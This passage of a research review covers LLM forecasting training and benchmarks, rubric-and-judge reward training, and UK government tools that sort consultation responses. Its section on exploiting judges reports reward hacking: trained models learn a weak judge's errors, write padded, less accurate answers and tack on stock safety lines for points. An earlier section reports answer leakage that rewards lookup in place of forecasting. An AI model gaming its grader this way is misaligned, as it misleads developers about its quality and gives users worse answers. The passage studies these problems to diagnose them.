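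Betting markets cover only what people want to bet on. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes how to turn news articles into open-ended questions instead. A language model reads an article and writes a question that the article answers, such as who will become a country's next finance minister. The answer must be the only correct one, appear word for word in the article, be no longer than three words and not be a number. These rules make answers easy to check, but they exclude much of what an economist would ask, such as why unemployment will rise or by how much.

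*AlphaBet* (2026) used the same approach to make 52,183 training questions from five news outlets. The reward depends on whether the model's answer is right and how well its stated confidence fits the result.

Several projects in 2026 trained larger models or let them gather their own evidence:

- *Future-as-Label* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more severely than the Brier score does. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting site Metaculus, reports that the resulting model scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions, compared with 0.211 for an untrained model seven times its size.
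- Mantic, a British startup, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 questions. According to the same review, it then matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a test on past questions.
- Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let a model search the web during training, so that the reward also shaped how it looked for evidence. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 at about 20 times the cost.
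- *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports that a trained 30-billion-parameter model forecast share prices better than all the leading models it was compared with.

Afifi and colleagues' model scored 0.002 better than Claude on 265 questions, which is far too small a difference to show that it is the better forecaster. If they calculated the score in the usual way, both models also did slightly worse than someone who answers 50 per cent every time. The cost saving is more convincing. The Metaculus review finds that training on resolved questions can bring small models close to the previous generation of leading models, though much of the evidence comes from tests on past events.

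To get a less noisy reward, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), an Oxford thesis, uses market prices as a stand-in for the true probabilities. If the price is 60 cents, the model is rewarded for answering 60 per cent whether or not the event happens. But a model trained this way gets no reward for correcting the market's errors. When Metaculus tuned a model's instructions to agree with its human crowd, the model did worse on live questions, averaging 2.76 points per question compared with 4.71 under the original instructions.

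### Leaked answers

Training a model to forecast past events works only if it can't find out what happened. If it can, training rewards attempts that find the answer, and the model gets better at looking things up rather than at forecasting. If the model can find the answers during a test, its score will overstate how well it forecasts.

The outcome may already be in the model's pretraining text. Telling the model to ignore it doesn't solve this. The Metaculus review cites an experiment that found a 52 per cent gap in Brier score when models were only instructed to act as if they didn't have the information. Search engines can also leak outcomes, because they sometimes give the wrong date for an article.

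The way questions are selected can also reveal their answers. Suppose a researcher collects resolved questions in June, and one of them asks whether a minister will resign before December. That question can have resolved by June only if the minister has already resigned, so a model could score perfectly on such questions by always answering yes. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested their model only on questions that were originally due to close before they built the dataset. They also made sure every test forecast came after the last training outcome, and used another model to look for headlines that revealed the result.

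Leaks have probably contributed to some premature claims. The review describes a system that seemed to beat the Metaculus crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952 (lower is better). The system's lead depended on a statistical correction applied only to its own forecasts, and an informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result.

The safest approach is to write the questions before anyone knows the answers. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a model that finished training on 25 August and was tested only on markets that opened on or after 31 August. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes training a model continuously on new questions as their outcomes arrive. Developers who work this way have to wait for events such as elections, however much computing power they have. Many of the training questions in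 the first project resolved within three to seven days.

### How AI compares with crowds and expert forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids leaked answers by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the other half from data series such as share prices.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above superforecasters on market questions. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

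The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, so FRI had to use statistics to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions two years later. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, whereas they normally discuss questions and update their forecasts. The company has a commercial interest, but FRI also lists the old baseline as a weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

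Another problem with market questions is that forecasters see a recent market price along with the question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026) used ForecastBench's published data to measure how much that price helps. On the benchmark's scale, always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. FRI's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price itself. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown, and none did clearly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system (76.6) and the superforecasters (75.6), who had also seen the prices, came closest to doing so.

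Metaculus runs a fairer comparison between AI systems and its professional forecasters. Both answer the same new questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots scored 20.03 points per question below the professionals. Metaculus put the gap at 1.25 points in spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put it at 0.26 for the summer. Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant. But four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot in the summer.

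On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth. The article does not give the winning margin. Questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and how much Brent crude oil would cost.

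The rules make this result less decisive than it sounds. Metaculus adds an average of four questions a week during a four-month season, or roughly 70 in all, and with hundreds of entrants, luck can easily affect the top places. Scores are averaged over time, which favours entrants who update often, and bots can do that without tiring. The human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and bots can't win prizes in the Cup (Metaculus, 2026). Metaculus lets people use AI, so some of the humans the bot beat may have done so. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, describes such tournaments as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

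These results suggest that the best AI systems are now about as good as expert humans on questions that resolve within a few months. They are weaker evidence that training on resolved questions is the reason. Most top systems take a general-purpose model and add software that searches for evidence and combines several forecasts. Jeffrey Liang, who built the Cup's winner, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. AI forecasting may therefore have improved largely because general-purpose models improved.

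### Questions that events can't answer

Many important questions resolve too late to train on. If a government wants to know how a school reform will affect earnings in 25 years, any model a developer hopes to train on that question today will be obsolete before the answer is known. Developers could instead use a short-term measure, such as next year's test scores, but this helps only if the measure predicts the long-term result, and establishing that takes decades of data.

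Short-term accuracy might be enough to tell us whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters with subject experts on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament on long-term risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. All 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well, so their short-term records give no reason to prefer either group's long-term forecasts.

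Forecasters can ask conditional questions about policies, such as what will happen to crime if a city cuts its police budget, but the answers can't be scored if the city doesn't cut it. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier FRI had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. This is the most direct evidence on whether skill at ordinary questions transfers to conditional ones, and it is discouraging, although models have improved since and FRI is preparing a new test.

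Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what a policy would cause. Suppose the economy has a 50 per cent chance of being bad this year and will stay the same next year whoever governs. The opposition has an 80 per cent chance of winning the election if the economy is bad and a 40 per cent chance if it is good. A perfect forecaster would give a 67 per cent chance of a bad economy next year if the opposition wins, and 25 per cent if it loses. A voter might conclude that an opposition victory would harm the economy, even though the election result would have no effect on it.

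The experts Astral Codex Ten interviewed suggested having AI forecast many combinations of conditions, so that it could compare cases that differ only in who wins. In the example, this would work once the forecaster separated good economies from bad ones. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but manageable for AI. But the method fails if the forecaster leaves out a condition that matters, the same difficulty economists have with causal identification.

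FRI is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome differs, which they can't do with real history. Success would show that AI can distinguish causes from coincidences. But because the game's rules are much simpler than a real society's, it would not show that AI can predict the effects of a real policy, such as a rent cap in Berlin.

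AI forecasters may also be least reliable about new technology. They often start from how frequently similar events have happened, which works poorly when there are few such events. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. These forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though this one surprise doesn't show that 5 per cent was a bad forecast. If they make similar mistakes about AI's social effects, training on ordinary news questions won't do much to prepare societies for those effects.

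No event can settle what is desirable, such as whether the higher pay from a minimum wage law is worth the lost jobs. Developers could instead ask a question with a checkable answer, such as whether most voters will support the law five years later. But voters may support a law that harms a minority, and a model trained on such questions would learn to predict the voters' approval.

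## Training AI with rubrics and judge models

A forecasting question needs a short answer that events will reveal, and most policy memos, legal opinions and essays don't contain such an answer. Developers can still train a model to write these documents by having a judge model grade each attempt against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, instead of an answer key.

### From criteria to a score

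Experts, or another language model, first write criteria for a particular question. The model in training answers the question several times, and the judge model marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0). The weighted share of criteria met is the reward:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is the judge's mark. After that, training works as it does with a verifier. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, point out that an answer key is just a rubric with one criterion.

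Suppose a city asks whether it should make its buses free to reduce car traffic. The rubric gives 5 points for an estimate of the effect on traffic that cites evidence, 3 for explaining how the city would pay, and 2 for proposing a way to measure success. An answer that gives an estimate that cites evidence and proposes a way to measure success, but doesn't explain how the city would pay, scores $(5+2)/10 = 0.7$.

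A second answer meets all three criteria and scores 1. Its estimate comes from a real study of another city, where the buses were half empty. In this city the buses are already full at rush hour, so free fares would mostly attract people who now walk, and drivers would stay in their cars. A third answer points this out and recommends buying more buses first, with a budget and a way to measure the results, but it scores 0.5 because it gives no estimate for free fares. Training on these scores makes the model more likely to write answers like the second and less likely to write answers like the third. A criterion about crowding could have prevented this, but the rubric's writer would have had to think of it beforehand.

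### HealthBench and *Rubrics as Rewards*

The best-known expert rubrics are in HealthBench, a 2025 test of how well models answer medical questions. It has 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, roughly ten per conversation. Jason Wei, who proposed the "verifier's law", co-wrote HealthBench, and the test illustrates his point that preparation can make a task easier to check. The survey reports that leading models doubled their average score within a year, but that their worst-case performance was about a third lower and they were still unreliable in emergencies.

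Few fields can afford to have experts write 48,000 criteria, so Gunjal and colleagues had language models write them instead. GPT-4o turned a reference answer into a short rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then used the rubrics to judge answers from a 7-billion-parameter model during its training. With the best rubric method, the trained model scored up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench than one trained on the judge's marks out of ten.

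A second experiment, on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, compared different sources of reward.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Judge gives a mark out of ten after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
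| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a good answer without any rubric produced about two-thirds of the gain from 23.9 to 35.9. The physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model wrote from reference answers. The exact weights also seem to matter little, since in another comparison a version without them scored 38.8 per cent and the full version scored 37.2 per cent.

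GPT-4o-mini scored the answers both in training and in the main HealthBench test, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what this judge model scores highly. But training with rubrics also did up to 7 per cent better than training with the simple mark on a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, where learning to match the judge's scoring doesn't help.

Model-written rubrics can also contain mistakes copied from the question. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". Of the rubric's 24 positive points, 4 are for explaining how immulcifiers work, so a model that said they don't exist could lose those points.

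### Grading research plans

Finding out whether a research plan works can take months, which is too slow for training. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) therefore takes its grading criteria from published papers. A language model processed each paper, described the research problem it addressed, and listed ten features that a good plan should have. The model in training received only the problem. A copy of the same model, frozen before training, received the list and graded the plans. This can work because grading a plan against a list of the features it should have is easier than writing a plan without that list.

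Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans for 100 research goals and preferred the trained model's plan in 70 per cent of comparisons. Its average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts found its plans more thorough but judged them the more feasible option only 36.4 per cent of the time.

Goel and colleagues also trained models on medical papers and on preprints from eight quantitative subjects, including economics. Scores rose by 12 to 22 per cent across the fields, but outside machine learning only other language models scored the plans. Where both models and experts compared the plans, their agreement was weak (0.297 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the study doesn't show whether they would have produced better research.

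The criteria also favour whatever the original researchers did. One problem was to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools. Its rubric required a trial-and-error method that the problem didn't mention. A plan that used another method would have lost that point even if it worked better.

### Law, writing and policy

The results in law are among the most encouraging. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) compared two ways of training a 4-billion-parameter model on court cases. One rewarded the model only for predicting the court's final order, and the other scored its reasoning against a rubric of the legal issues in the case. Rubric training raised the reasoning score from 4.02 to 4.77, about the same as a model nearly seven times as large. It also improved predictions of the final order more than training on that order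 alone did. This may be because outcome-only training fully rewards lucky guesses, while a rubric can give partial credit for sound reasoning.

*LegalEvolver* (2026) combines the two kinds of reward. It checks the predicted charge, statute and prison term against the real ones and uses a rubric to score how the model searches for legal sources. An attempt that never searches gets no points from the rubric. In both projects, a prediction counts as good if it matches the court's decision, whether or not the court was right.

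For *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) worked with experts in Chinese law to write criteria for style, content and reasoning, and training on the resulting scores improved all three. But a model can raise its style score only by writing more like existing judicial documents, down to sentence length and how often it uses conjunctions. Using the content rubric to choose among answers from five models raised the average result from 49.6 to 60.3, but a general-purpose reward model with no list of legal criteria reached 68.0.

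Creative writing is harder to put into criteria. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) measured how much of an expert's judgment a rubric conveys to a weaker judge. They used a strong model, Claude Opus 4.1, as the expert and trained a small model to write short stories. Training directly on the expert's scores raised the stories' scores by 39 points out of 100, but needed around 100,000 of the expert's assessments. Training with a weak judge and a rubric based on the expert's comments achieved up to 35 per cent of that gain, and revising the rubric later added little. Training the weak judge to reproduce the expert's full written assessments, and then using it to train the small model, achieved about 80 per cent of the gain.

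On a second task, planning AI safety experiments, rubrics did no better than the weak judge's original instructions, while training the judge on full assessments recovered the whole gain. Experts may therefore be able to show much of their judgment in examples but not write it down as a list, or at least not as one that a weak judge can apply. The expert was itself a model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a human expert's judgment could be passed on to a weak judge.

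Policy analysis seems to have tests but no comparable training experiments yet. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026) had three older models write recommendations for public agencies, and experts rated most of the recommendations practical enough to act on. *PRBench* (2025) supplies more than 19,000 expert criteria for over 1,100 tasks in law and finance, and found that models often reached conclusions through incomplete reasoning. Developers could train models on criteria like these, but the good results in medicine may not carry over, because economists disagree about the right answer more often than doctors do.

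### How models exploit the judge and the rubric

Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including answers that exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models then marked the answers against the same rubrics.

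Before training, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel on about 17 per cent of medical criteria. Training made these errors much more important. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged the model to have just learned to satisfy. Early in training, all three panel members rejected 39 per cent of these judgements. By the end they rejected 65 per cent, so most of the apparent improvement was false. On HealthBench, the trained model's score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though the training reward kept rising. Gunjal and colleagues had also used GPT-4o-mini as their judge.

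The most common mistake was to give full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. In the bus example, a judge might award all 5 points for estimating the effect on traffic without citing evidence. Judges also credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted an answer because it was on the right topic. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, with the same proportion of each kind.

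Even a perfect judge model can only score answers against the rubric it is given. In the medical experiment with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when using the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when judging overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, training made the answers more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), much less concise (−2.91) and worse overall (−1.02).

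Mahmoud and colleagues think this happened because about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. Someone writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could be wrong, misleading or irrelevant. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false. It could also earn points for safety by adding a standard line about seeing a doctor. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench have a milder imbalance, with 76 per cent of their weight on including things.

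The experiment doesn't prove that this imbalance caused the decline, since nobody retrained the model with different weights. The judges that worked without rubrics were also language models, with biases of their own.

Criteria about specific facts don't always help a judge model tell true answers from false ones. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) compared correct medical answers with answers that contained invented information. Criteria that checked a specific fact were about 1.37 times as likely as other criteria to be met by neither answer. A criterion that neither answer meets can't distinguish between them, however carefully the judge applies it.

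### Biases in judge models

Judge models tend to overrate long answers. In early experiments by Goel and colleagues, plans grew much longer, partly for this reason and partly because a longer plan is more likely to mention something on the list. Fluent writing can also hide errors. *PReMISE* (2026) gives the example of a shop that accepts returns of electronics for 30 days. If the rubric asks only for a helpful, factual and clear reply, a judge may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises 60 days.

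Judges also favour answers from their own model family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found this bias even with objective criteria that a simple program could check, though it was much weaker than when judges chose between two answers directly. In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written an answer made little difference, so the judges may be responding to a familiar style or to the kinds of evidence they would use themselves. If a developer trains a model with a judge from the same family, this bias could reinforce habits the two already share.

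Writing quality is especially hard for models to judge. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) collected 1,800 pairs of grammatical, accurate texts of similar length and tested whether models could pick the one people preferred. Standard reward models did little better than guessing. Models that reasoned before choosing did better, but their accuracy varied greatly between genres. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that weak judge models couldn't distinguish human experts' writing from a model's.

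### Attempted repairs

The simplest fix is to use a better judge. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a better judge cut the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. A panel of judges from different model families also reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. Better judges cost more to run, and developers of the most capable models may have no stronger model to use as a judge.

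Developers can limit length directly, as Goel and colleagues did by penalising plans of more than 750 words. Rubrics don't always produce padding. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on expert criteria for following instructions made answers a third shorter and raised their average score from 0.756 to 0.795. The gain in score is small, and the researchers measured it on the same questions they used to choose the best version of the model.

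Better criteria help too. *RubricBench* (2026) tested whether judges could pick the answer that people preferred. With rubrics they wrote themselves, the best judges were right just under 60 per cent of the time. With human-written rubrics, accuracy rose to about 85 per cent and then levelled off, so judges still made mistakes even when told what to look for. *Aligning Autoresearch* instead had models develop rubrics from examples of expert writing. These rubrics separated human papers from a model's more clearly when the human papers were well written, which suggests that the rubrics measured quality and not just human style.

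Another approach changes how the marks for each criterion are combined. Some criteria are harder to meet than others and are better indicators of an answer's quality, so Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, accounted for this with a statistical method from educational testing. The method raised scores by 1.7 points on average, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on the hardest criteria. However, it can't add missing criteria or resolve conflicts between existing ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) found conflicting criteria among the automatically written rubrics in its own experiments.

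Developers can also stop training before the gaming gets bad. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100, because a stronger judge's scores had stopped following the training judge's at around step 120. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains why a growing gap between two judges' scores is informative even if both judges are biased. A constant bias, such as always giving 5 points too many, doesn't widen the gap, so a widening gap means that the model is learning what one judge in particular rewards. But if the judges share a bias, a model can exploit it without widening the gap. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings by planting known biases in a judge, so that they could tell when a model began to exploit them.

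### Whether rubrics can close the gap between fields

The optimistic view is that rubrics can do for law or policy what answer keys did for mathematics. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that judging work by separate criteria makes it possible to check work that has no single right answer. It also describes research in which combining verifiable and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone. Experts can write the criteria once, and a judge model can then apply them millions of times. If judges keep improving as fast as other models, many of the failures described above could become rare. Most of the experiments that measured those failures trained small models, and several used judges that are now old.

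The opposing view is that rubrics mainly pass on what experts already believe. Lean will accept a proof even if it shows that every living mathematician was wrong about something, but a policy analysis that shows the people who wrote its rubric were wrong will probably lose points. *JudgmentBench* (2026) calls it an open question whether rubrics made from reference answers work in professions where experts dispute those answers. Agreement among several judges doesn't help much, since they may all be applying the same mistaken criterion. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) notes that rubrics can give consistent measurements without measuring the right thing.

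*Into the Unknown* (2026) has some of the best evidence on what rubrics miss. Scientists set open research problems, and AI agents wrote papers on them. Rubrics prepared in advance covered about 97 per cent of the major weaknesses that the scientists later found. But the gaps were concentrated in the papers that the scientists criticised most, and many of the criticisms that the rubrics missed or misjudged were about scientific merit. The study recommends using rubrics to check necessary conditions and leaving judgments of merit to experts.

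So far, rubric training has mostly taught models to cover the points a competent expert would expect. That is useful, as it would be in a junior analyst who always remembered the cost, the evidence and the legal issues. But a field also makes progress when someone shows that the usual expectations are wrong, and none of these experiments tested whether rubric training helps with that.

Researchers could test this by training a model on rubrics for policy analysis and then asking it to predict the unpublished results of policy trials. If its predictions improved along with its rubric score, the criteria would be capturing something about how policies work, which would support the optimists. If only the rubric score rose, the model would have learned what experts like to read.

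A harder test would use a question on which experts disagree. Economists who expect a higher minimum wage to reduce employment could write one set of rubrics, and economists who expect no effect could write another. Researchers would train a copy of the same model on each set, then give both copies the data from a large new experiment. If both copies reached the conclusion that the data supported, training on rubrics would have produced a way of weighing evidence that can correct the experts who wrote them. If each copy defended the view of the economists who wrote its rubrics, the training would only have reproduced their disagreement.

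## Government use of AI for consultations, policy analysis and rules

Governments use AI in policy work, so far mostly to sort, draft and summarise text. Officials can fairly easily measure how much time this saves and roughly check whether the AI sorted or summarised the text correctly. It is much harder to find out whether they then make better decisions.

### How Consult sorts responses

Before changing a policy, the UK government often publishes its plans and invites anyone to comment. It runs about 600 of these consultations a year, and some get more than 100,000 responses. Officials or contractors usually read a sample, agree on a list of common themes, and then read every response and record which themes it contains. This can take months and cost up to £100,000, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* by the Incubator for AI, a team of government engineers.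 The team built a tool called Consult to do most of this work.

DSIT's *Consult*, an official record from May 2025, describes how a language model (GPT-4o at the time) sorts consultation answers by theme. The model first adds background to the consultation question so that it makes sense by itself. It labels each answer as for or against the proposal and groups the answers into batches by label. It then lists the themes in each batch, merges similar ones and rewords them neutrally, so that "unfair to small shops" might become "effects on small shops". Officials can edit the list. Finally, the model rereads every answer and assigns it themes from the list, with reasons.

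In a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, for example, the list of themes might include freedom of choice and the price of healthy food. Someone who writes that adults can decide for themselves and that fruit costs too much would count towards both. Officials can then see how many people raised each theme and read the original answers.

### How well Consult agrees with people

The evaluations of Consult give each answer an F1 score, the measure that Hufe and colleagues used for scanned records, with 1 for a perfect match with a reviewer's themes. Suppose a reviewer picks themes A and C, and Consult picks only A. Everything Consult picked is right, so its precision is 1, but it found only half of the reviewer's themes, so its recall is 0.5. The score is

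$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

The table shows the average scores from three consultations in 2025. The water consultation has two scores because two groups of experts reviewed it.

| Consultation | Size | Consult and reviewers | Reviewers and each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures in Scotland | about 2,000 responses | 0.76 | not measured |
| Water regulation | over 50,000 responses | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
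| Health and disability benefits | 87,738 answers checked | 0.82 | 0.71 |

For the benefits consultation, 125 people checked the themes Consult had assigned to each answer. They left the themes unchanged for 73 per cent of answers, while two people checking the same answer ended up with identical themes 65 per cent of the time. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) concludes that Consult agreed with the reviewers more than the reviewers agreed with each other.

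This comparison favours Consult, because the reviewers saw its choices first and changed only the ones they disagreed with. Suppose two reviewers each correct a random fifth of Consult's choices, so each agrees with Consult 80 per cent of the time. They both leave the same answer alone 64 per cent of the time ($0.8 \times 0.8$). Even if they make the same correction whenever they both change an answer, they agree with each other only 68 per cent of the time. The reviewers would therefore agree with Consult more often than with each other, even if every correction fixed a real mistake.

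The UK government's announcement about the water consultation, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, also makes a comparison that favours Consult. It reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. Matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. A third group of people who agreed with each of the others 55 per cent of the time could match at least one of them up to 77 per cent of the time. The F1 scores in the table are a fairer comparison, and they show a smaller lead for Consult.

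The Department for Transport built a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.75 when people sorted the answers without seeing the tool's choices, and 0.93 when they corrected its choices. The gap is large, but the two tests used different consultations, so it doesn't show exactly how much the tool influenced its reviewers.

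In an early test of Consult, two policy advisers sorted 200 answers to each of three questions by theme, and a senior adviser decided which themes were correct. Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62 per cent of the time, while the two advisers matched them 70 to 73 per cent of the time. But the two advisers agreed with each other only 62 per cent of the time, so there isn't one clearly right way to sort the answers. Consult probably sorts them about as well as an ordinary official, and newer models may do it better.

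### How much time it saves

Consult is much faster than people. In the early test, it took three minutes to do what took a person six hours, and DSIT calculates that it was 400 times cheaper. It sorted the responses on water in about two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. In the Scottish evaluation, the median check took 23 seconds. At that pace, the experts could check about 3,400 answers in 22 hours, so people probably never checked how Consult had sorted most of the responses. The water team did separately read the responses from organisations with a stake in the industry.

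Agreeing on the themes is still slow. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe et al., 2025) reports that the Scottish officials found this stage tiring and that it didn't get easier with practice. Users of the transport department's tool spent an average of 160 minutes on it for every 100 responses they read. The department estimates that its tool saves 50 to 70 per cent of the total cost and time of a medium-sized consultation. This is far less than a factor of 400 because people still have to review themes, manage the project and write the report.

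The UK government expects Consult to save officials 75,000 days of work a year, worth £20 million, once the whole government uses it. According to the UK government's *Consult* (2026), departments had to join a waiting list in July 2026 because demand exceeded capacity, and the government plans a full rollout in 2027.

### Views that few people hold

Consult can assign only the themes on its list. In Scotland, reviewers marked 14 per cent of answers as containing something not on the list. They did this nearly 800 times in all, compared with 47 times for Consult. They later found that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult generated at the start, but were not on the list that officials approved. The officials thought they should have changed Consult's original themes less.

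By the time of the benefits consultation, reviewers found a missing theme in only 4.5 per cent of answers. Incubator for AI also checked whether Consult changed the order of the most common themes, and found that they moved by half a place on average. But it left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of the answers to a question, which would exclude a point made by 240 out of 5,000 people.

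That makes sense if officials want to know what most people think, but a consultation isn't a vote. If one nurse points out that a proposed rule would stop clinics from treating a dangerous reaction to a cosmetic injection, her response may matter more than a thousand general complaints about cost. The transport department's tool therefore looks for rare themes separately. Officials accepted 92 per cent of its suggestions without major changes, but they read only a sample of the responses, so they couldn't know how many rare points it had missed. In the tests where people had made their own lists first, the tool found 124 of their 165 themes. Half of the themes it proposed didn't match any of theirs. Some of these may have been real points that people had overlooked, and others trivial or invented.

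AI-written summaries have a similar weakness. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise 1,000 opinions on questions such as tariff policy, and asked respondents whether they held a minority view. Every model represented minority views less well than other views. Consult keeps and counts the original answers, so officials can at least check them.

Tests so far have found little sign that these tools treat some groups unfairly. Consult's scores were almost the same for people with disabilities (0.819) and people without disabilities (0.815). The transport department found no consistent differences by age, education or ethnicity, but its data came from paid online volunteers, only 11 of whom were 70 or older. It also didn't test whether its tool was more likely to leave some groups' concerns off the list of themes.

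### Different models, different themes

An AI tool can sort consultation responses accurately and still give officials only one of several possible pictures of public opinion. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what food shops must stock if they accept food stamps. All four identified whether a comment supported the rule with 93 to 96 per cent accuracy. But when the models generated their own themes, one averaged 137 and another 237, and different models rarely used the same labels, although some of this was a difference in wording.

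Suppose a shopkeeper writes that fresh fruit would rot before he could sell it. One model might classify this under costs to small businesses, another under food waste and a third under access to food in rural areas. All three are reasonable, but an official who sees only the totals could form a different idea of what worries people depending on which model was used. Economists have the same difficulty when competent teams reach different results from the same data.

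The models' deepest disagreements disappeared when they were given a list of 17 themes written by experts. Najera and colleagues argue that the list only hides these disagreements, because a comment that makes several arguments still has to fit one category. They suggest comparing several models and having people read the comments on which the models differ. In their study, a human reader who saw all the models' labels for 40 comments often came up with an interpretation that none of the models had offered.

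### Campaigns and public trust

Many people respond to consultations through organised campaigns. The benefits consultation received 47,983 responses, but the UK government says only 14,763 came directly. Another 32,788 came through a campaigning platform that asked its members its own questions. Benefits and Work's *Green paper responses published as DWP switches to guerilla tactics*, from a website for benefit claimants, says people did this because the official consultation left out some of the most important issues, such as a proposed change to who qualifies for disability payments. If a consultation asks the wrong questions, sorting the responses better can't fix that.

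Consult also did worse on the campaign responses at first. It scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored only 0.48 against each other. In a second test against one reviewer, its score rose to 0.86. The evaluation gives no reason for the increase and describes the results as encouraging.

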